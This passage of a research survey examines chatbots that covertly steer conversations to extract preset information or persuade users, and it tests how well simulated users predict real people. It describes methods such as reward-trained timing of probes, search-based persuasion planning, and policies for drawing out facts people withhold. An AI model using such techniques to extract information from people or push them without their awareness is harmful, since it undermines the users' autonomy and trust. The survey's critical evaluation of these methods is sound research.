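Wallis has a more basic objection to part of this work. Wallis had spent years building BDI dialogue systems, but one section of the 2022 paper is titled "The wrong approach: BDI with intention recognition". The usual method is to work out what the user wants, find a matching plan and follow it. Working out what someone wants from what they say is extremely hard, and Wallis argues that a system can do without it.

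In Wallis's booking system, each plan was a form with blanks to fill in. If the user's message filled a blank, the conversation was going well; otherwise, the system looked for another form that could use the message. A caller who mentions the Waldorf Hotel while booking a flight probably wants a room, and the system can switch to hotels without any theory of the caller's mind. Wallis later concluded that the forms don't need goals attached to them. The system only has to detect whether its behaviour fits with the user's and try something else when it doesn't.

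A conversation that Wallis takes from earlier research shows the appeal of this view. A child says he is hungry, and his mother asks whether he has done his geography homework. He asks what there is to eat, and she asks for the capital of Brazil. She never answers him directly, yet both manage the conversation. On Wallis's account, the child only has to notice that his usual way of getting food isn't working and try another, without deducing his mother's goals.

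This objection mostly doesn't apply to the PIVOT system, because the intentions it tracks are its own. Conv-BDI likewise defines an intention as a goal that the system has committed to. To decide whether to ask about earphones, the system needs to know whether it already has the answer, which it can check without knowing why the user likes fishing. The objection applies more directly to designs that infer the other party's state of mind. Even there, BEDA's comparison with random beliefs shows that estimating what someone knows can help, at least when the list of possible facts is short and fixed.

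Wallis's alternative has had less testing than the designs Wallis criticizes. The paper applies it to casual conversation by interpreting transcripts from an online chat room, and Wallis writes that a full implementation is still out of reach. But the PIVOT system has a somewhat similar component, an abruptness detector that only estimates whether a message fits the topic and the conversation so far, with no record of the user's goals or the system's.

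## Can a system learn when to ask?

The BDI-based system asks its question as soon as its detector accepts a wording. Its designers wrote that rule by hand, and a better rule might sometimes wait until later in the conversation or give up after a refusal. Other researchers have trained the dialogue policy or had the system simulate the rest of the conversation before each move. In both approaches, the chat model no longer chooses the move, whereas tool-mediated interaction still lets it choose and changes only the format.

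### A small model that decides when to ask

Huang and colleagues built ProChatIP for their customer service chatbots, which also try to get a preset piece of information from the customer. Before each reply, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the conversation and decides whether to ask now. The chat model then writes the reply. If the decision is yes, it must answer the customer, explain in a linking sentence why it has a question, and ask it. If the decision is no, it only answers. In symbols,

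d = CS(h, I) and r = LLM(h, I, d),

where CS is the small model, h the conversation so far, I the information the chatbot wants, d the decision (1 to ask, 0 to wait) and r the reply.

The small model learns to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward for the decision in the first exchange, R₂ for the second, and so on. The discount γ is 0.99, so a reward loses 1% of its value for each exchange of delay. The researchers set these rewards:

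| Decision | Situation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The customer gives the information | +2.0 |
| Ask | The customer refuses or gets annoyed | −1.0 |
| Ask | The customer ignores the question | −0.2 |
| Wait | The customer has just refused | +1.5 |
| Wait | The customer has just ignored a question | +0.3 |
| Wait | The chatbot also waited last time | −2.0 |

Any other decision earns nothing. The large penalty for waiting twice is there because a model that never asks would otherwise avoid every refusal.

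Training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o mini wrote eight rules, such as asking after the chatbot has answered the customer's last question and waiting if the customer avoids answering. It then wrote 600 conversations to illustrate the rules, and the small model learned to predict the right decision in each.

In the second stage, the small model made the decisions in 500 conversations with simulated customers. These had instructions to refuse under certain conditions, for instance if a question was too complex or had nothing to do with the topic. Training then adjusted the model's parameters θ after each decision:

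θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log CS(d | h, I).

G is the discounted total of the rewards from that decision onwards, and α sets the size of the step. A decision becomes more likely if good results followed it and less likely if bad ones did.

### What the rewards encourage

In one of the paper's example chats, a customer asks how a company's cash flow changed between 2011 and 2012. The chatbot's goal is to find out the company's total commercial mortgages over three years. The paper prints the chat without rewards, so the rewards below are inferred from its rules.

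| Exchange | What happened | Reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chatbot asks a related question but doesn't get the figures | −0.2 | −0.20 |
| 2 | It brings up the mortgages and the customer refuses | −1.0 | −0.99 |
| 3 | It only answers | +1.5 | +1.47 |
| 4 | It only answers again | −2.0 | −1.94 |
| 5 | It asks for the figures and gets them | +2.0 | +1.92 |

The total is 0.26. Getting the figures in the first exchange would have earned 2.

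These rewards give a chatbot very little time to lead up to a question. A chatbot that waits twice and then succeeds earns 0 − 1.98 + 1.96 = −0.02. In the fishing chat, the system wrote two preparatory messages, about waiting and about music, before it asked about earphones. Under ProChatIP's rewards, it would have earned much more by asking about earphones immediately, as long as the user answered.

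Under these rewards, a chatbot that asks, is refused, backs off once and then succeeds earns −1 + 1.49 + 1.96 = 2.45, more than one that succeeds immediately. If the customer refused four times and the chatbot backed off each time, it would earn 1.88 without ever getting the information. Reducing the reward for backing off from 1.5 to 1 would remove the incentive to get refused.

In another example, the customer refuses twice and the chatbot doesn't ask again in the remaining six exchanges. Huang and colleagues think this was the best it could do with such a reluctant customer. Under their reward rules, though, the chatbot earns about −10, while it would have earned −7.7 if it had asked eight times and been refused each time.

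The small model can choose whether to ask but not whether it is refused, so these oddities may have done little harm. But they matter to anyone who wants to reuse the method for patients, because leaving a patient alone is often the right decision.

### Asking at once and then backing off

The researchers compared ProChatIP with the better of their two prompting methods, in which the chat model itself decides whether to ask. The figures are averages across two collections of questions about companies' finances, with 1,200 simulated chats for each.

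| Chat model and method | Got the information | Probes rejected or ignored | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 85.8% | 50.3% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, ProChatIP | 87.4% | 24.6% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 61.3% | 60.2% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, ProChatIP | 74.1% | 36.7% | 3.0 |

With GPT-4o mini, success rose by only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance, but the share of rejected probes halved. Qwen, the weaker model, improved clearly on both measures.

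ProChatIP's average of 1.9 exchanges is surprisingly low for a system that is supposed to wait for the right moment. Chats end early only when the chatbot gets the information, and a chatbot with no instruction to ask averaged 7.6 exchanges. If ProChatIP's failed chats were about that long, its successful ones would have averaged only 1.1, which means that in most of them the chatbot asked in its first reply and the customer answered.

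The researchers also tested each training stage alone. With GPT-4o mini, the averages were:

| Training | Got the information | Probes rejected or ignored | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 87.4% | 24.6% | 1.9 |
| Written examples only | 76.3% | 14.4% | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.9% | 42.2% | 1.9 |

ProChatIP seems to have learned more about when to stop asking than when to start. Reinforcement learning made the model ask more often, and the written examples taught it to hold back. On the second collection of questions, the model trained only by reinforcement learning succeeded almost as often as the full version (80.9% against 81.3%), but customers rejected or ignored 64% of its probes, compared with 35% for the full version. If nearly all of those probes were in chats that failed anyway, the model made seven or eight unsuccessful probes per failed chat,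 while the full version made two or three.

Knowing when to ask is a useful skill, but the experiment doesn't show that it takes a trained model. ProChatIP's instructions for the linking sentence were also more detailed than the prompted chatbot's, so better wording may explain some of the difference. A simple program could use the same instructions, always ask in its first reply, and pause after a refusal. If it did as well as ProChatIP, the small trained model would add very little.

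Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a much stronger chat model. ProChatIP got the information in 92.1% of chats, compared with 86.0% for prompting, and the share of rejected probes fell from 34.3% to 17.5%. But it answered only 76.4% of the customers' questions, which is a customer service chatbot's main job, while the prompted version answered 92.5%. The paper's "overall user satisfaction" score doesn't reflect this because it is the average of a coherence score and the share of probes that customers accepted, converted to the same scale, rather than a rating by users.

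ProChatIP did worse when the information had little to do with the customer's question. On the first collection, its success rate fell from 97% on hand-picked easy cases to 89% on hand-picked hard ones, and rejected probes rose from 9% to 21%. The researchers attribute this to the system being able only to ask or answer. It can't bring up music first to make a question about earphones fit.

PIVOT would also be a harder test in other ways. ProChatIP succeeds whenever it gets the information, even after several refusals, and no single clumsy message can fail the chat. The chat ends once it has the information, so the chatbot never has to return to the original topic or avoid asking again.

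Six people also had five chats each with every chatbot. They played customers with a set question but could choose whether to answer the chatbot's questions. ProChatIP did best on every measure. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to represent ordinary customers, and these six had already helped score the simulated chats.

### Simulating the conversation before replying

Programs that play chess or Go choose a move by working out what might follow it. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, applied a similar method to conversation, without training any model. Their system, GDP-Zero, tries to persuade people to donate to Save the Children. Before each reply, it repeats four steps:

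1. It picks a sequence of moves to explore, such as an emotional appeal followed by a question, and has ChatGPT write both sides of the conversation.
2. At the end of that sequence, it has ChatGPT suggest which moves could come next.
3. It estimates how well the conversation is going. To do this, it adds a request for a donation, has ChatGPT write the user's answer ten times, and averages scores that run from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation.
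4. It updates the average result of each move in the sequence.

After a fixed number of rounds, it makes the move it has explored most often.

In the first step, the system has to balance moves that have worked well against those it has hardly tried. It picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the move's average result so far, N(a) is how often the system has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. Suppose it has tried an emotional appeal 12 times with an average of 0.5, and a question about the user's own children 4 times with an average of 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) The appeal gets 0.5 + 4/13, or about 0.81, and the question gets 0.3 + 4/5 = 1.1, so the system explores the question next.

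Unlike the possible moves in Go, the replies a user might give can't all be listed. If the system stored one unlikely reply and built on it, everything after that could be misleading. GDP-Zero therefore stores the sequence of conversational moves and generates several versions of the wording.

The search is slow. With 5 rounds, Yu and colleagues needed 18 seconds per reply, and ChatGPT, acting as judge, rated the planned reply more persuasive than its ordinary one in 51% of comparisons. With 50 rounds, planning took 740 seconds and the planned reply won 59% of the time. For live chats with crowdworkers, they limited planning to about 35 seconds. The 40 people who talked with GDP-Zero rated it 4.38 out of 5 for how convincing it was, against 4.10 from the 35 who talked with ordinary ChatGPT. GDP-Zero also scored as more natural and less manipulative. The average stated probability of donating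 was 0.79 in the GDP-Zero group and 0.73 in the ChatGPT group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, replaced the tree of moves with repeated rehearsals. Their planner, NRPA-GD, gives every move a weight w and simulates conversations to the end, choosing each move a with probability

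P(a) = e^w(a) / (the sum of e^w over all the moves).

After each rehearsal, the planner goes through the best conversation so far. For each move in it, the planner raises that move's weight by α(1 − P(a)) and lowers the weight of every other move b by αP(b). If there are four equally likely moves and α is 1 (a value chosen for illustration), one update raises the chosen move's probability from 25% to 48%, so the planner quickly comes to favor moves that worked. A two-level version runs a complete search of this kind inside each step of another, and can take up to 100 rehearsals.

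| Planner | Time | Preferred to ChatGPT's ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero | 636 seconds | 58.7% |
| NRPA-GD, one level | 239 seconds | 68.6% |
| NRPA-GD, two levels | 1,039 seconds | 77.5% |

These results are for the charity task, again with ChatGPT as judge. If Wang and colleagues measured time per reply, as the GDP-Zero paper did, the best planner takes about 17 minutes to write a message. Faster models and parallel simulations would shorten the wait, but the operator would still pay for every simulation. ProChatIP only has to run a very small model once per reply.

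In June 2026, the same group added a description of the user. In *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the planner simulates conversations with a user who has a given personality and way of making decisions, such as someone curious who analyses everything before choosing. In persuasion and bargaining, these simulated users can also resist, for example by stalling or questioning a charity's credibility.

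With Qwen2.5 14B, the two-level version persuaded 98.5% of simulated users to donate and reached a deal every time it bargained as the buyer. Its prices averaged 0.69 on the scale where 0 is the seller's target price and 1 is the buyer's, compared with 0.44 for the best earlier system using the same model. For the television listed at $275, that means paying $218 instead of $239. This 56% improvement is in the price score, though the paper's introduction describes it as a higher success rate.

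More rehearsal helped when the user resisted. With GPT-4o mini and one level of search, going from 5 rehearsals to 20 raised the deal rate from 72% to 91% and the donation rate from 75% to 98%. In emotional support, where the user wants the conversation to work, five rehearsals were enough for a perfect score on one of the two collections. The paper gives no running times.

Scores this close to perfect are suspect because the planner receives the user's description, and the same language model plays the user in both the rehearsal and the real test. The planner therefore practises on nearly the same user it will later have to persuade. A planner that had to guess the user's personality might do much worse. In Wang and colleagues' results for the charity task, GDP-Zero, which has no such description, succeeded with 33% of simulated users, while ordinary prompting succeeded with 47%. Looking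 ahead can apparently make things worse if the imagined user is wrong.

Search also optimizes only what its designers score. NRPA-GD and UP-NRPA receive a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, minus a tiny penalty for each turn. In PIVOT, a planner with that reward would probably ask the hidden question straight away. To find a smooth transition from fishing to earphones, it would also have to score every message for abruptness, as the BDI-based system does for its next message. Nobody appears to have tried this.

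### Users who hold something back

PIVOT's users had nothing to hide, but a patient may not want to admit to drinking, and someone accused of a crime may leave out the most damaging facts. For such cases, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that decides how to ask, a method they call reinforcement prompt selection (*RPS*).

The system plays a lawyer meeting a client. For each question, a small network picks one of four sets of instructions for the language model. With the first set, the model asks open questions, such as what happened that day. With the second, it pins down particular facts, and with the third, it checks details against each other. With the fourth, it confronts the client with gaps in the story, for example by asking whether anything physical happened during what the client called a talk.

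The network's reward is the share of the remaining gap that a question closes:

reward = (gap before − gap after) / gap before.

In an invented example, reducing the gap from 0.8 to 0.6 earns 0.25, and so does reducing it from 0.2 to 0.15. If each reduction weren't divided by the previous gap, getting the last facts would earn very little, even though they are often the hardest to get.

The 1,000 test cases were built from Chinese criminal records. A language model sorted the facts of each case into helpful, harmful or neutral for the defendant, and then played the client. The client could leave out a harmful fact unless asked about it directly, and then had to answer truthfully. After ten rounds, the trained policy scored higher than any single questioning style and two other automatic methods for improving instructions. When the cases contained more detail, it started behind some of the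 fixed styles and overtook them later. Open questions followed a similar pattern, probably because very specific questions early on leave much of the story unexplored.

These results don't establish that the policy uncovered more secrets. The score takes each fact the lawyer extracted, finds the most similar fact in the case file, and averages the similarities. A lawyer who learned one fact exactly and missed everything else would get a perfect score. The main results also don't separate harmful facts from harmless ones. A real client could lie when asked directly about a harmful fact, but the simulated client always admits it, so the test rewards asking the right direct question.

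Still, ProChatIP can't choose between ways of asking. A system for PIVOT could use the same kind of policy to choose between a direct question, a preparatory remark and ordinary small talk, as long as its reward also accounted for abruptness.

### Learning from human interviewers

All of these systems learn from language models or practice with them. *YIELD* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) instead provides 2,281 real conversations in which one person draws information out of another. Most are oral history interviews or court proceedings, and the rest are academic and journalistic interviews. They average 171 turns, compared with 13 to 20 in earlier collections commonly used to train dialogue systems.

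They use the term "information elicitation agent" for a system that questions someone on behalf of an institution, such as a hospital's check-up chatbot. PIVOT supplies a single question, but an interview can go in many directions, and the interviewer often learns what is worth asking only after hearing an answer. If someone unexpectedly mentions having worked at NASA, for example, that could be more valuable than anything on the interviewer's list.

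De Lima and Yang trained three small open models on these conversations in two ways. One was to imitate the human interviewers. The other gave more weight to questions that led to informative answers. They measured how informative the answers were by counting the people, places, events and other named things that the interviewee mentioned for the first time. Later answers also counted, though for less, so a question that produces little immediately but leads to a good story can still be given more weight.

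Both methods made the models write more like interviewers. In the academic interviews, real interviewers' turns averaged 17 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary instructions averaged 40, and the trained versions averaged 11 or 12. The trained models also moved to new subjects about as readily as people did, while models with ordinary instructions tended to stay on old ones.

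Crowdworkers liked the prompted models' questions better, however. They read 100 excerpts and rated possible next questions out of 5, including the one the real interviewer had asked:

| Source of the question | Moves the interview forward | Probes effectively |
|---|---|---|
| Real interviewer | 3.89 | 3.71 |
| Prompted models | 4.25 | 4.17 |
| Trained by imitation | 3.65 | 3.57 |
| Trained with extra weight on informative answers | 3.70 | 3.45 |

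De Lima and Yang point out that the trained models' ratings are closer to the real interviewers', and suggest that the raters rewarded longer, more polished questions. They may be right, but sounding like an interviewer is only useful if it gets better answers, and nobody answered these questions. Giving extra weight to informative answers didn't clearly improve on imitation. The experiment cut the interviews into pieces of six turns, so the models had no examples of an interviewer returning to a subject half an hour later.

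The collection could still help train systems to follow up on an answer or change the subject. It is less likely to teach them how to ask about earphones during a chat about fishing, because people being interviewed expect questions.

An interviewer also has to decide what is worth asking about. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, tested how 11 open models made this choice in October 2026. At each of 100 steps, a model scored seven opinions that an imagined interviewee might hold, and the software pursued the highest-scoring one. The opinions came from 71 controversial topics. One Qwen model covered about 45 topics in an interview, while a small Phi model covered 23 and stayed on each for longer. A developer who picks a chat model therefore also picks an interview style, perhaps unknowingly.

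The models also differed in how they treated information they already had. De Lima and Yang examined the Qwen model's scores for opinions very similar to one the interviewee had already confirmed. When the instructions said that repeated information was less valuable, the average score was 0.26 with the earlier answers in view and 0.82 without them. When that instruction was removed, the average with the answers in view was 0.89. The instruction hardly changed the scores of some of the smaller models.

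## Do results with simulated users hold for people?

ProChatIP's refusal rates, the planners' near-perfect donation rates and the bargaining gains from the tool format all come mainly from chats in which a language model played the human. In many of these experiments, a language model also scored the result. PIVOT, unusually, used people both to chat with the model and to score the result.

Researchers simulate users mostly for practical reasons. *SimulatorArena* (2025) points out that studies with people are expensive, slow and hard to repeat, and *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) adds that simulation reduces the need for private data. Sato and colleagues recruited 200 people to get 200 chats, while ProChatIP's designers could run 1,200 simulated chats on each collection of questions. A planner that rehearses a conversation up to 100 times before each message couldn't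 rehearse with people.

### How to build a simulated user

The simplest method is to tell a language model who it is and what it wants, then let it chat. VagueBench, the test in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, adds strict rules. In one example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 a person and with a private room. The assistant sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The model playing the user has a list of the missing facts, the kinds of question that should bring out each one, and a reply to give. It follows five rules:

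1. If a question matches a missing fact in meaning, give that fact. "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" gets the budget.
2. If a question matches nothing on the list, deflect with a reply such as "you decide for me".
3. Never volunteer a fact.
4. Release each fact only once. If the assistant asks again, repeat it or point out that it has already come up.
5. If one question matches several facts, give them all.

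These rules make scoring easy because the researchers know what the user is holding back. But under them, the assistant never loses goodwill by asking. In the fishing chat, a user who followed these rules would answer the question about earphones just as readily if it came right after the remark about the poor catch. Researchers can use such a user to test whether a system gets its answer, but not whether it sounds abrupt. Under the third rule, the system also gains nothing by waiting, whereas one of PIVOT's users mentioned swimming before the system asked about it.

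VagueBench checked its scoring against human judgement. On 50 replies, a language model and two graduate students agreed about which facts the user had revealed almost as well as the students agreed with each other (kappas of about 0.80 and 0.84). This supports the scoring but doesn't test whether people would have replied as the simulated users did. VagueBench acknowledges that real users give partial answers, change the subject or refuse, and that its results are therefore probably an upper bound.

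### People and simulators on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of simulated users with people. The researchers used τ-bench, a common test of customer service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer on the same 165 airline and shop tasks, with GPT-5.2 always as the agent. An automatic check counted a chat as a success if the company's database ended up in the right state.

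The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its chats with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of chats. These simulators were easier to serve because they supplied more details at once and complained less. Among people's messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with people themselves, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models had trouble following the task.

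Simulated users also tend to reveal more about themselves than real people do, which matters when the system is trying to learn something from them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six simulators that relied on prompting wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users generally revealed more about their relationships, past and plans, and gave more praise. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that real users' first messages covered 56% of what they wanted, while two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still revealed much more at the start.

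Simulated users can understate a model's success with people as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the shop tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks GPT-4o had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had always completed. With people in the United States, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed, but only 39.0% of the time on those where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of the first gap is statistical, since a model that fails a task five times in a row will sometimes succeed on the sixth try with any user, but that can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

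Across the six levels, the rates averaged 45.2% with these participants and, by design, 50% with simulated users. Averages can be this similar even when there are large errors in both directions at individual levels. GPT-4o also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of chats) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%).

In a separate test on all 115 shop tasks, changing only the model that played the user raised GPT-4o's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. This 8.9-point difference is larger than ProChatIP's six-point lead over prompting with GPT-5.2.

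### Customers who lose interest

In both τ-bench studies, the researchers gave the people a task to carry out. Someone who has agreed to return a pair of shoes has no reason to lose interest halfway through, but someone talking to a model that has a hidden objective might lose interest.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their children. The parents were free to leave, and 793 of the conversations ended in a payment. Chen paused a sample of the conversations at several points and had Claude write the parent's next message. A language model then classified both the real message and the simulated one.

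Simulated parents showed about the right level of interest when they were modeled on parents who eventually paid. Parents who didn't pay resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. They seemed to be considering the purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost.

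Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or evasive. This brought its average level of interest close to the real one, but mostly by making it less interested in general, so it now understated the interest of parents who later paid. ProChatIP's simulated customers had similar instructions to refuse in certain situations. Such instructions can produce a realistic number of refusals without placing them in the conversations where real people would refuse.

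Simulated users respond more favorably than real ones, and Chen's results suggest that the size of the gap depends on what the system does. After a sales pitch, the user considered the offer in 75.2% of simulated replies, compared with 45.3% of real ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 4.7% and 3.5%. Simulation would therefore help a pushy system more than a gentle one, which would distort comparisons between them, and training against such users would teach a system to push.

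The neutral questions are the closest thing in this study to a PIVOT probe. Real parents resisted after 9 of 85 such questions and simulated parents after 2, but this difference could be due to chance.

Some newer simulators are too argumentative rather than too agreeable. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time after both challenges and endorsements. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. On a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50% of challenges and 33% of endorsements, while Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back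 less often than people. Language models labelled all the reactions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### What simulation gets right

Simulators do better at ranking systems than at predicting what one person will do. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries chat with four models and judge them, then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment in the role of each participant. The simulated participants recovered the broad order in which people preferred the models. But a person's own earlier choices predicted their choices much better than the simulation did, and the simulated participants talked about different subjects from the real ones. In *SimulatorArena*, simulators given a profile of the user rated assistants in roughly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.7, where 1 is the same order). The tasks were mathematics tutoring and document writing,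 where the user wants the assistant to succeed.

Skills learned with simulated users can also carry over to people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports this for an assistant that asks clarifying questions. But people answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, which the simulation hadn't predicted. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. If so, a system that asks questions only for its own aim has less time than a helpful one before people stop answering.

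### Persuasion under a stricter judge

*Persuasion Should be Double-Blind* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) examines conversations in which a language model wrote both sides. In one, someone who wants to invest in a shopping mall brings up city growth, which is the persuader's argument for investing in housing. Real persuaders don't get this help, because they can't read the other person's mind and the other person doesn't know their strategy.

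In this February 2025 study, GPT-3.5 assessed success in two ways. In the first, it took the role of the person being persuaded and judged whether the persuasion had worked. In the second, it inferred what that person believed and wanted, then checked whether the persuader had addressed both. For example, someone will go to the post office only if they want to send a letter and believe the post office is open.

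| Collection | Who wrote it | Success, direct question | Success, belief and desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersuasionForGood | People | 88.87% | 79.87% |
| DailyPersuasion | GPT-4 | 90.75% | 54.80% |
| CToMPersu | Separate models for each side | 90.82% | 82.02% |

With the direct question, GPT-4's conversations looked slightly more persuasive than the human ones. With the second method, the success rate fell by 36 percentage points for GPT-4's conversations and by 9 for the human ones.

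The stricter judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Zhang and Zhou didn't compare either verdict with what people did, such as whether they donated. Their own collection, CToMPersu, also had an advantage, because its persuader had instructions to address beliefs and desires in turn and its persuadee had instructions to end the conversation willing to go along. A high score on a test of beliefs and desires mostly shows that the models followed these instructions. Still, the success rate can fall from 91% to 55% when only the judge's method changes, so by itself it is weak evidence of how many people a system would persuade.

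### Can a language model judge naturalness?

LLM judges are most reliable when they have something definite to check. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), six judges applied specific written criteria and agreed closely with human graders, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.87. In *ToolTurns*, the kappa was 0.68 for whether an agent had completed the task and 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue. Ranking the agents by dialogue quality gave a very different order from ranking them by completion rate (a correlation of 0.23), so an agent's quality score was poor evidence of how often it completed the task.

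The results for naturalness are mixed. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) found that on 360 conversations about programming, its judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.70 and ranked the systems in the same order. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) also found that language models' ratings closely followed human ones. But in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's scores for style correlated at only 0.35 with people's, even after the researchers had worked hard on the prompt. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), the correlation for naturalness was 0.08, but that study used only 12 dialogues, and its human raters hardly agreed with each other, so there was no consistent human rating for the judge to match.

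A judge can rank systems correctly over hundreds of chats and still misjudge many individual messages, because some of its errors cancel out. The errors wouldn't cancel out in PIVOT, where one abrupt message makes the whole chat fail. Untrained GPT-4o missed most of the abrupt messages there.

Judges may also favour polished writing. Zhang and Zhou's judge scored GPT-4's conversations 4.97 for coherence and real human conversations 4.29. A judge with this preference could easily approve a fluent but off-topic question, such as one about coffee in a chat about tattoos.

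### The rater and the person in the chat

Zhou and colleagues asked participants to rate the agent after each chat, and had GPT-5.1 rate the same chats. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than the participants did, by over half the width of the scale. The gap could arise because GPT-5.1 is a machine or because it had not been the customer in the chat. No published study appears to have tested whether outside human raters agree with the person in the chat about whether a message was abrupt.

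There are reasons to expect users and raters to differ, besides the fact that raters are looking for odd messages. PIVOT's users had just read a few invented facts about themselves, one of which was the subject of the hidden question. Someone who has just read that they are particular about audio equipment may find a sudden question about earphones less strange than a real user would. A user can also be stricter than a rater. A question about drinking may follow smoothly from a story about a party and still upset someone who is worried about how much they drink.

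The person in the chat can misjudge whether the agent succeeded. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the chats that failed the automatic check. Some were probably right, because the check could reject a valid solution, but a customer can't see whether a refund reached the database. The person's own judgment matters more for abruptness, because a patient who finds the questions jarring may stop chatting whatever a rater thinks.

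### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

This ranking runs from the strongest to the weakest evidence that a system can pursue a hidden objective with people. It assumes studies of similar size and quality, so ProChatIP's test with six people isn't necessarily stronger evidence than a large simulation.

1. **Randomized experiments in which people act for themselves.** The trial of chatbots that collected personal details belongs here, as does the eight-week test of hidden political persuasion. Participants could refuse, lie or lose interest, as real users can.
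2. **Chats with people who play a role, scored by other people.** PIVOT's users reacted to the wording as people do, but they had nothing of their own to protect, and the raters had to guess how the messages felt.
3. **Human ratings of messages that nobody answered.** The ratings of interview questions are an example. They are evidence of how a question sounds, but not of what it would get someone to reveal.
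4. **Comparisons between systems that face the same simulated user, with a definite outcome such as a price.** A large difference is reasonable evidence that one system is better, especially if it appears with several simulators. It is weaker evidence if the winner is also pushier.
5. **Success rates with simulated users, read as predictions for people.** The planner that persuaded 98.5% of its simulated users may do far worse with real ones, since changing the simulator alone can move a rate by nine points.
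6. **An LLM judge's ratings of naturalness or persuasiveness in simulated chats.** If nobody has checked the judge against people on the same kind of message, both the conversation and the verdict may reflect what language models like. *ProactiveEval* did make such a check, but its judge also played the users.
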